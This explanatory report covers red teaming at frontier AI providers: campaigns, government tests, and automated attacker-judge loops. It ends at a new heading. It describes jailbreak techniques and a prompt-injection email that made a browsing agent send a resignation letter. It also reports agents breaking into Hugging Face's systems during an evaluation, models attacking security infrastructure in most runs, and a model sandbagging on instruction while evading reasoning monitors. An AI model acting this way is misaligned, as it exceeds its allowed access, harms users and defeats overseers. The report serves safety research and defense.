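# Red teaming and the maturity of safety evaluation at frontier AI providers

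## What red teaming is and how it differs from other safety tests

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model or product. Testers act as someone who wants the system to fail or intends to misuse it, and try to expose harmful abilities, weak protections and unintended behaviour. The testers may be staff, outside specialists, paid members of the public or other AI models. Providers, the companies that develop models and offer them to others, run these tests before and after release and usually describe the results in a system card, a report published with the model.

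A 2023 US executive order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", and this definition has been widely repeated. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) counted eight mentions of red teaming in the order but still found the idea vague. The definition does not specify which risks the testers should look for, who should take part, what resources they need or what happens to the findings. The US government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, and no binding definition has replaced it in the literature.

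### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the group that modelled Soviet behaviour in its exercises. The National Security Agency applied the practice to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems and reported the weaknesses they found. Commercial security firms later expanded it to include breaking into buildings and deceiving staff.

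*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contained an early call to apply red teaming to AI, but left open how far the lessons of older red-team exercises would carry over. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. By July 2026, some of the testers were AI models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one that the company trained to attack its other models.

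Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has lost part of the military practice it came from. A military red team questions the plan itself, including whether to go ahead at all, while AI red teams mostly attack a model that has already been built. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and urges AI testers to attack the ordinary software around a model as well. Both criticisms seem fair, but providers' documents mostly use the term in the narrower sense of attacking an existing model.

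### Benchmarks, uplift studies and audits

Red teaming is one kind of safety evaluation, a term that covers any test whose result bears on whether a model is safe to train, release or use. Three other methods often accompany it, and each is used to answer a different question.

| Method | Question | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Can a determined tester find a way to make this system fail? | Particular failures, with a record of how they came about |
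| Benchmark | How does the model score on a fixed set of tasks, compared with other models? | A score |
| Uplift study | Do people perform a harmful task better with the model than without it? | A difference between two groups |
| Audit | Do the provider's claims and practices meet a stated standard? | A judgement on the provider |

A benchmark has standard tasks and scoring, so anyone can compare results across models and over time. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes red teaming as the better method for finding new risks and benchmarks as the way to measure them afterwards. For example, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of DALL-E got sexually explicit images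 past the existing defences by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden thing. A benchmark could not have tested for this trick before someone thought of it, but once testers have found it, a provider can turn it into a fixed test and run it on every later version.

An uplift study is a controlled trial with human participants. In the Forum's biology example, one group gets an AI model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The gap between the groups' results indicates how much risk the model adds to what people could already do. A high benchmark score cannot show this, because a model may know a lot and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. The drawback is that uplift studies take time and need people to take part.

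Audits examine the provider as much as the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that executives of six AI companies signed a White House document in September 2026, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels would grade how much confidence such an audit deserves. A red-team exercise is a poor substitute for an audit. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier computer security work, which holds that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who mistake it for one may share less about their vulnerabilities.

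### Capability, safeguards and propensity

"We tested the model for cyber risk" can refer to three different kinds of test. A capability test measures what the model can do. A safeguard test checks whether the protections around that ability hold. A propensity test examines what the model tends to do without being asked.

In a capability test, the provider wants to see the model at its strongest. The Frontier Model Forum recommends running the test after the model has learned to follow instructions but before the provider adds protections, using any tools, prompting or further training that a realistic adversary could use. Drawing out the model's abilities in this way is called elicitation. What counts as realistic depends on the threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. For example, someone who pays for access through a programming interface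 has different means from someone who has stolen the model.

Safeguard tests come after capability tests and check trained refusals, input and output filters, and monitoring. Confusing the two kinds of test gives false comfort. If a model declines to answer a biology question, the tester learns something about its refusal training but almost nothing about its knowledge of biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) therefore asks developers to separate refusals from real limits of ability.

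Propensity is the hardest of the three to measure, because the test has to create an opportunity for bad behaviour without requesting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, reports findings on both capability and propensity. In a capability test, testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, and the model could escape detection by the monitors that read its written reasoning. Propensity tests of whether Astra respects safety restrictions while it works found fewer violations than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The propensity result is reassuring only as far as the test situations resemble real ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

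### The bare model and the whole product

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish an AI model, the trained algorithm, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with software, data, hardware and an interface. A model-level test examines the model directly, while a system-level test examines what users encounter, including filters, tools, account checks and the people who respond to alerts.

Results from one level do not transfer to the other. The system card's figures on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training to refuse) come from attacks on the main model without OpenAI's production safeguards, and the company notes that they measure a single layer. The product should be harder to jailbreak than those figures suggest, but it may be easier to attack in other ways because it has parts that the bare model lacks. For example, a test of the bare chat model would miss prompt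 injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in web pages or email that the model reads, to divert it from its task.

The choice of level also involves trade-offs in timing. Ahmad and colleagues note that an early version without protections can reveal emerging abilities, but it is often awkward to use and so may understate what the finished model can do. Only the released product has every protection in place, including enforcement against abusive accounts, but by then the public already has it. System-level results are also noisier. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

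A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own work or product. By adding its own instructions, documents and tools, the deployer creates a system that the provider has probably never tested. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy therefore calls for new safeguard tests when a model gains a tool or becomes part of a larger system.

### From a threshold to a release decision

Most large providers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests and required protections. The provider begins with a threat model and names in advance a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. It then tests for that capability, often starting with the evidence that takes the least effort to gather. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may first check whether the new model is weaker than one it has already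 judged safe. If that check is inconclusive, it can test for a specific skill that experts regard as the bottleneck between a novice and serious harm. If no bottleneck remains, it can simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. In practice, developers often run these assessments in parallel.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection. Company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the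 decision.

Cyber capability went through the whole sequence in 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls.

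In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led sessions, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that took control of the host computer. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the threshold had been met. The benchmarks alone would have been weak evidence for this, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in real systems. The expert sessions matched its wording much more closely.

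The protections then had to be tested too. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test propensity, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation during which its agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new test deliberately gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI also monitored Astra's actions, with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

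OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the broad set of protections listed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Neither that overview nor the announcement two days earlier reports what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. Models that reach the same threshold can be released in different ways. In November OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and offered it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

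Safety checks are also no longer limited to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a check at release would have come too late.

### What a red team can and cannot prove

A red team can prove that a flaw exists by recording a successful attack, which others with the same access can try to repeat. If the team finds nothing, it has shown only that its members did not find a flaw with the access and time they had.

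If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. Even if the attacks were independent samples from one fixed population, that rate would produce no successes about one time in twenty (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049). Real attackers also look for whatever the testers left out, and testers' habits leave out a good deal. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, people under time pressure kept returning to a risk area where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Models and safeguards also change after the test ends. On 9 September OpenAI amended the Astra system card to state that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

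Capability tests have the same weakness, since a model that fails a task might have passed with better elicitation. A framework can allow for this by placing the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. OpenAI's August announcement followed this approach. The company tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and more than three weeks later it concluded that Astra had.

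The value of a clean result depends on how the provider tested. In this report, maturity means how far a provider's methods are defined in advance, valid, repeatable, independently checked and tied to decisions. It describes the quality of the testing, not the safety of the model. A provider with mature methods may well report that its model is dangerous, and a system card can list no problems because the provider barely looked for any.

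## How a human red-teaming campaign is run

A red-teaming campaign tests one model, one product or one kind of risk within a set scope. In OpenAI's 2024 white paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues divide the work into four steps: choosing testers to suit the goals, deciding which version of the model they get, giving them an interface and instructions, and turning the testers' findings into evaluations. The provider first has to decide what to test, and afterwards someone has to sort the findings, fix the problems and check the fixes.

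### Deciding what to test

The provider first draws up a threat model and a list of areas to test, based on early evaluation results, expected gains in the new model's capabilities, past trouble with its content policies, and the ways people are likely to use the product. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area with a question or hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. In cybersecurity, for example, testers might ask whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or possible for people with less expertise.

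Testing for the most dangerous capabilities requires narrower questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested for biological risks in 2023. Anthropic and outside experts first agreed on the most worrying threat models and the barriers to such attacks, then chose tasks that would show whether an AI model removes one of those barriers. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed the model on this basis. Defining the barriers first helps evaluators avoid overreacting to one alarming answer, because serious harm requires precise and reliable information across many tasks.

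The main weakness of this step is that the provider's staff usually make the first choices, because they see the early results first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and drew attention to this problem. A company's predictions about how its model will affect the world shape who takes part in a red-teaming exercise and what they look for. Testers may never look for a harm that the company has not thought of. Outside experts can add areas to test, but this works best if they join before the scope is settled.

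### Choosing the testers

The areas on the list determine which testers the provider needs. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias. Testers may be individual specialists, academic groups, specialised firms or members of the public who compete for prizes. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest choosing testers who differ in education, age, gender, location and languages. A provider's own staff can do the testing when the model is too confidential to share, and they can test it early to give the outside testers a starting point.

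Red teams need more than technical skill. Majumdar and colleagues cite research which found that most employees who do red teaming have little proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical subjects. They also cite work showing that most testing processes cover only English. A clean result in English is weak evidence of safety in other languages, and testers cannot judge whether an answer is harmful if they do not speak its language. A varied group of testers can also provide data for later evaluations. When OpenAI tested the speech functions of GPT-4o, it collected a wide range of voices and accents, which it then used to check the model's performance and refusals across different speakers.

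Testers need more expertise to judge outputs as models improve, and Ahmad and colleagues expect this need to keep growing. A layperson may be alarmed by a virology answer that a virologist would recognise as useless, or may overlook one that is dangerous.

Providers can build this expertise by hiring the same testers repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company works with red-teaming organisations over many launches so that they already know its policies and safeguards. This saves time, but returning testers may bring the same blind spots to each launch. Outside testers can also have interests of their own, since many work in research or business, where early access to an unreleased model is an advantage over competitors.

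### Why access changes the result

The provider next decides which version of the model the testers will use and how much of its inner workings they will see. These choices can lead the same testers to quite different conclusions.

| Access | What the result can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot of the model | New abilities, while there is still time to change the training | Later training may make the finding obsolete |
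| Release candidate | Behaviour close to what users will encounter | Enforcement against abusive accounts may still be missing |
| Safeguards off | What the model is able to do | It does not show how hard the product is to misuse |
| Safeguards on | How well the protections hold | A refusal can hide the ability behind it |
| Safety monitor's reasoning visible | Why an attack failed and where the protection is weak | Real attackers would probably need longer to find the same flaw |

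The safety monitor in the last row is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks any that break the provider's rules. Testers who can read its reasoning learn why it blocked them and can adjust their next attempt, whereas an ordinary user would see only a refusal and have to guess.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had unusually deep access when it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the safety monitors' reasoning. OpenAI could switch off individual protections so testers could examine one part at a time, and it disabled the system that bans abusive accounts.

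This access made the testing more efficient, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that the institute found some failures that would be much harder for attackers without such access and expertise to find. Towards the end of the most intensive period, an attack that got past all the filters required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing it. Those flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account, perhaps before the attack was finished.

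CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards, side by side, to separate the effect of the safeguards from the limits of the model. If an attack fails only on the version with safeguards, the safeguards stopped it. If neither version gives useful help, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out.

The interface also affects what testers can do. API access lets them run many attempts by script, while the consumer product is better for imitating ordinary use. A specialised testing platform can show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which is useful because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

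### Instructions and the testing itself

Testers usually receive a description of the model, its known limits and its existing safeguards, along with a list of priority areas and instructions for recording what they find. Ahmad and colleagues recommend letting testers follow their own ideas in an exploratory campaign. In a structured campaign, the organizers assign the areas and threat models in advance. This makes the results easier to compare, but testers who follow a list too closely will miss problems that aren't on it.

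Microsoft used both approaches for Bing Chat, its first product based on GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 of the company's experts in law, policy, security and other fields first explored the model without any safeguards from Microsoft. In the second round, more than 50 experts tested the application with its safeguards in place, in weekly sprints. They worked from a list of known risks but also found new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities accordingly.

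Human testing is slow and expensive. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards in 2025. Ahmad and colleagues concede that smaller organisations may not be able to afford this form of red teaming at scale.

The work can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers, read disturbing material and often write some of it themselves. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity, particularly for members of marginalised groups. They recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Automated tools can take over some of the repetitive testing and reduce how much of the material people have to read.

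### Recording and sorting the findings

A useful report lets someone else reproduce the failure. In OpenAI's campaigns, a typical entry contains either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, along with the kind of risk, a severity rating and a note on how the tester chose it. This format suits a chatbot better than an agent, which may call tools, open web pages and change files over hundreds of steps. For recent models, OpenAI therefore asks its outside testers to submit the full record of an attack.

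The reports can be dangerous, because a working jailbreak is useful to an attacker until the provider fixes the flaw. The provider has to restrict access to them and agree with the testers on when they may disclose a finding.

During triage, the provider decides whether each example breaks one of its policies. If no policy applies, the provider must write one or change what it wants the model to do. This can be harder than finding the problem. Testers of GPT-4o discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This posed a risk of fraud and impersonation, and it was also a fault in the product, which was supposed to use only its preset voices. Testers and providers may disagree about what counts as harmful, and the provider has the final say.

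Many reports do not pass triage. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. A count of "serious findings" thus depends on the provider's thresholds as well as on what the testers found. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make such counts easier to compare.

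### Fixing, retesting and repeatable tests

The right fix depends on which part of the system failed. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports during its work on biological safeguards. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to further train the classifiers that separate safe content from harmful content. UK AISI attacked the system again after each round of fixes. The two teams met about once a week between May and August 2025, and UK AISI concluded that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger.

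Repeating the original attack is the minimum for a retest. It shows whether the provider has blocked that attack, but a small variation may still work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried known jailbreaks from earlier campaigns, tested systematic variations on them and searched for new techniques. The old attacks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. However, the search for new techniques uncovered more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI had to add further protections.

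The last step is to turn the findings into tests that the provider can easily rerun. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, after open-ended testing had exposed gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like the testers'. In DALL-E 3, a language model prepares each request before the image generator receives it. OpenAI used GPT-4 again to check whether this language model had refused a forbidden prompt or rewritten it into something acceptable.

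Such tests preserve what the testers learned, but they lose value over time. A test built from last year's attacks is a poor measure of how a model handles new ones. Later models may also pass it so easily that it no longer distinguishes between them, which is why OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from its Astra evaluations. A provider therefore needs new campaigns even if it has a large library of old findings.

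### GPT-4 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. The Frontier Model Forum reports that 41 researchers and professionals took part, with expertise ranging from chemistry and nuclear risks to economics, law and education. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on risks it had seen in earlier models and partly on growing user interest. The experts had access to early versions of GPT-4 and later to versions with protections still in development. OpenAI first tested the areas it guessed were most dangerous, then adjusted its priorities as results came in.

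The campaign identified risks that prompted further research and testing. OpenAI reduced many of them through technical changes and policy enforcement, but some remained. The Forum describes the exercise as useful for gaining insight into a new kind of model but acknowledges that it was not a comprehensive evaluation.

OpenAI's campaign for GPT-5.6 in 2026 was much narrower. The company had four private red-teaming organisations look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. The testers got access on 3 June and worked for more than a month, using both human experts and automated methods. Their version behaved like the real product but also showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and the labels that the classifiers assigned to each request. OpenAI says it had never given testers this much insight into its safeguards.

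Triage for GPT-5.6 had two stages. An attack first had to produce prohibited answers to several test requests, as judged against written criteria for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks, because its highest priority was blocking attacks that let an agent carry out extended cyber work. OpenAI states that it mitigated all findings from these four organisations before launch.

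The two campaigns differ partly because OpenAI needed to learn different things. In 2022 it had little experience with such a capable model and wanted to find out what could go wrong. By 2026 it had specific protections to test and a definition of the failure it feared most. A narrow search probably gives better evidence about those protections, but it is a poor way to discover unfamiliar harms.

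Four private organisations also tested Astra before its release. This time they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policies and leave the model able to do the prohibited work. Astra was probably harder to break than GPT-5.6, which fits OpenAI's other results, but the testers may also have had different access. OpenAI says they could see the blocking decisions at different stages but doesn't mention the monitor's reasoning, which the GPT-5.6 testers could read. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and its safeguards.

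### Tests by the US and UK governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with a team that combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents. The team first used early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released product. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

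The vulnerabilities looked harmless at first because other protections in the product seemed to make them unusable. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself and got around those protections. The chain of exploits worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of receiving the report. NIST, the US standards agency, confirms in general terms that CAISI's work with the company led to security improvements. OpenAI's account does not mention a retest by CAISI, so it is better evidence that the fix was quick than that outsiders confirmed it.

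UK AISI, a UK government body, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and found a universal jailbreak. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. According to OpenAI, expert testers needed six hours to develop the jailbreak. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final protections worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

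OpenAI reports a retest of the launch configuration with different attacks, which outside testers had found in separate campaigns against the cyber safeguards. The final version blocked all of their verified high-severity jailbreaks, which is decent evidence that the updates helped. The retest does not replace a check by UK AISI, whose team had broken the earlier safeguards on every request and would have known best how to attack the new ones.

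UK AISI had similar success with GPT-5.6. It tested the model in several rounds, and although OpenAI improved the protections after each one, it found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain every time. Its experts often found them within hours, and the attacks seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. The private organisations had tested the same model for more than a month, and OpenAI had dealt with everything they found. Someone who read only about that campaign could easily have formed too favourable a picture.

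### Is the model the right target?

Majumdar and colleagues object that most red teaming neglects how models interact with users, software and institutions. They propose a second level of red teaming that follows a system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, before anything is built, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how the project might affect different groups. During design, it would look for harmful interactions between components and check whether the planned human oversight is practical. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the field of use would take part alongside the technical testers.

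According to CSET, how much a model helps a cyber attacker depends on the attacker's skill, how the attacker uses the model and the network under attack. A test of the model alone can partly imitate the first two, but it leaves out the network. CSET acknowledges that testers have limited time and that testing whole systems is difficult.

Some red-teaming exercises now test the whole system. Microsoft tested Bing Chat as an application after testing the bare model. When UK AISI examined OpenAI's biological safeguards, it also tested the finished product end to end and found configuration errors that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI calls this part of the work especially beneficial. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on combining ordinary software flaws with a weakness in the AI, so testing the model alone would not have found it.

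These cases answer part of the criticism by showing that providers do let testers attack whole products. They also show that testing only the model can miss a lot, as the critics claimed. The broader proposal from Majumdar and colleagues remains largely untested. By the companies' accounts, the testers had no say in whether to build the product and did not follow it into the organisations that would later use it. CSET suggests a modest addition, in which providers first release a product to a small group of users and tell the red team what those users do with it, so that the team can test for behaviour it had not anticipated.

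## How automated red teaming works

In automated red teaming, software writes the attacks, runs them and scores the results, so a provider can test far more inputs than people could write by hand. The attacker writes the attacks, the target is the model or product under test, and the judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. The attacker and the judge are usually language models, but sometimes a short program can be the judge, for instance when it only has to check whether an answer contains a social security number.

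### The loop

Most systems follow some version of this procedure:

```
for each goal in the threat model:
    attempt = attacker writes a first attempt
    repeat until the budget for this goal runs out:
        response = target responds to the attempt
        score = judge rates the response against the goal
        save the attempt, response and score
        if the score reaches the threshold:
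            keep the attempt as a finding
            attempt = attacker writes a different attempt
        else:
            attempt = attacker revises the attempt
```

People make the main choices before the loop starts. They set the goals, the budget and the score at which a response counts as a failure.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes an early automated red teaming system built at DeepMind. A language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier checked the replies for offensive language. The question-writing model had no special training and worked from a one-line instruction, yet 3.7% of its questions, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply. The researchers typically took a few minutes to find an instruction for a new kind of test.

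Later systems differ mainly in how the attacker produces its attempts.

| Method | How it produces attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Runs the same list against every model | Finds nothing new |
| Generated variants | Rewrites attacks from an existing pool | Tends to stay close to the originals |
| Multi-turn attacker | Reads each reply and adapts its next message | Every conversation differs, so results are harder to compare |
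| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Practises against a target and becomes more likely to repeat what worked | Settles on a few tricks |
| Simulated scenario | Gives an agent a task, tools and a chance to misbehave | The agent may recognise the test |

A provider can use several of these methods on the same model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested old jailbreaks and also ran new rounds of attacks with its latest internal attacker models.

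### Why attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker much more effective. When Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker for drawing offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7% to more than 40%. However, it kept repeating one successful attack, asking what someone would do if they were invisible, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examined how an automated attacker's attacks become less varied during training. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a judge marked each attack as a success or a failure. Training then made the successful attacks more likely. From the first round, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole, so each update narrowed the range of attacks the attacker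 wrote. After 24 rounds, the variety of attacks had fallen by about half, and more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words.

The problem did not show up in the success rate. With eight attempts at each of 26 test requests, the attacker could eventually break the original target on all of them.

Training the target to resist the attacks did not prevent the narrowing either. After 12 rounds, an attacker facing a fixed target had lost half its variety, while one facing a regularly updated target had lost only a tenth. By round 24, both attackers had lost about the same amount. Tava ran each version only once and did not check the judge against human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. The general pattern matches what Perez and colleagues saw four years earlier with different models.

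### Rewarding variety

A common remedy is to reward the attacker for trying something new as well as for succeeding. In its simplest form, the objective is:

**score = success + w × novelty**

Success is the probability that the attack works, novelty measures from 0 to 1 how much the attack differs from earlier ones, and *w* is the weight the designers give to novelty.

Suppose an attacker can choose between a familiar trick that works 90% of the time (novelty score 0.1), a less familiar one that works 60% of the time (0.6), and random text that never works (0.9).

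| Attack | Score with w = 0 | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar trick | **0.90** | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Less familiar trick | 0.60 | **1.20** | 2.40 |
| Random text | 0.00 | 0.90 | **2.70** |

With no weight on novelty, the attacker repeats the familiar trick. With a weight of 1, it finds the second weakness, which the provider might otherwise have missed. With a weight of 3, it produces useless text because originality alone gets the highest score. The novelty scores also have to change during the search, so that the second trick loses its bonus once the attacker has used it many times.

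Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed a more elaborate version at OpenAI, described in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model generate a long list of varied goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for making each attempt different from the previous ones. Their measure of difference focused on style and tactics, so the attacker gained little by reusing a tactic on a new subject. They also penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise seem original by adding arbitrary text.

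The researchers multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them. In the example above, multiplying success by novelty gives 0.09 for the familiar trick, 0.36 for the less familiar one and zero for the random text. The attacker therefore can't make up for complete failure on one aim by doing well on the other.

In tests against GPT-4 Turbo, an attacker trained mainly for success succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks scored only 0.02 for diversity. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 but almost never succeeded. The full method succeeded 79% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.14. A provider looking for flaws to fix is better off with the lower success rate if the method finds several kinds of attack.

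The extra reward can also make training unstable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that it sometimes improved both the success and variety of attacks, but in other runs training collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Another option is to change how the attacker searches. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes a method that samples attacks in proportion to their reward instead of pursuing only the best one. An attack with half the reward of the best one should then still appear about half as often.

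Diversity scores also need checking. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from an earlier method scored fairly well for diversity but looked much the same to a human reader. In Tava's experiment, a diversity measure based on shared wording barely changed, while one based on meaning fell by half. A provider that claims to have tested with varied attacks should explain how it measured variety, and somebody should read a sample of the attacks.

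### What providers use now

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker built to test Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can read pages and act for the user. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before finalizing it. It has an advantage over real attackers because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning.

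In one test, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks found in this way and released it to all Atlas users.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in 2026, trains alongside the models it attacks. It earns a reward for causing a failure, while the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could score well by refusing to do anything. Each scenario's threat model specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.

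OpenAI says that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to discover more diverse attacks. Tava's results give some reason to doubt this, since updating the target only delayed the attacks' loss of variety. But that target received little training, and GPT-Red faces a group of different defenders, so its attacks may not lose variety in the same way. Figures on the diversity of GPT-Red's attacks during training would be better evidence than either argument.

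Anthropic uses a similar loop to look for bad behaviour that nobody has requested. In its automated behavioral audit, an investigator model sets up a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can rewind the conversation and try another path. According to a summary titled *Automated Behavioral Audit*, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. A separate judge scores the target on roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour, including honesty and safety. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on this audit.

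Anthropic has also released *Petri*, an open-source tool that lets other researchers run similar audits. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a check for implausible behaviour by the investigator.

### Checking the judge

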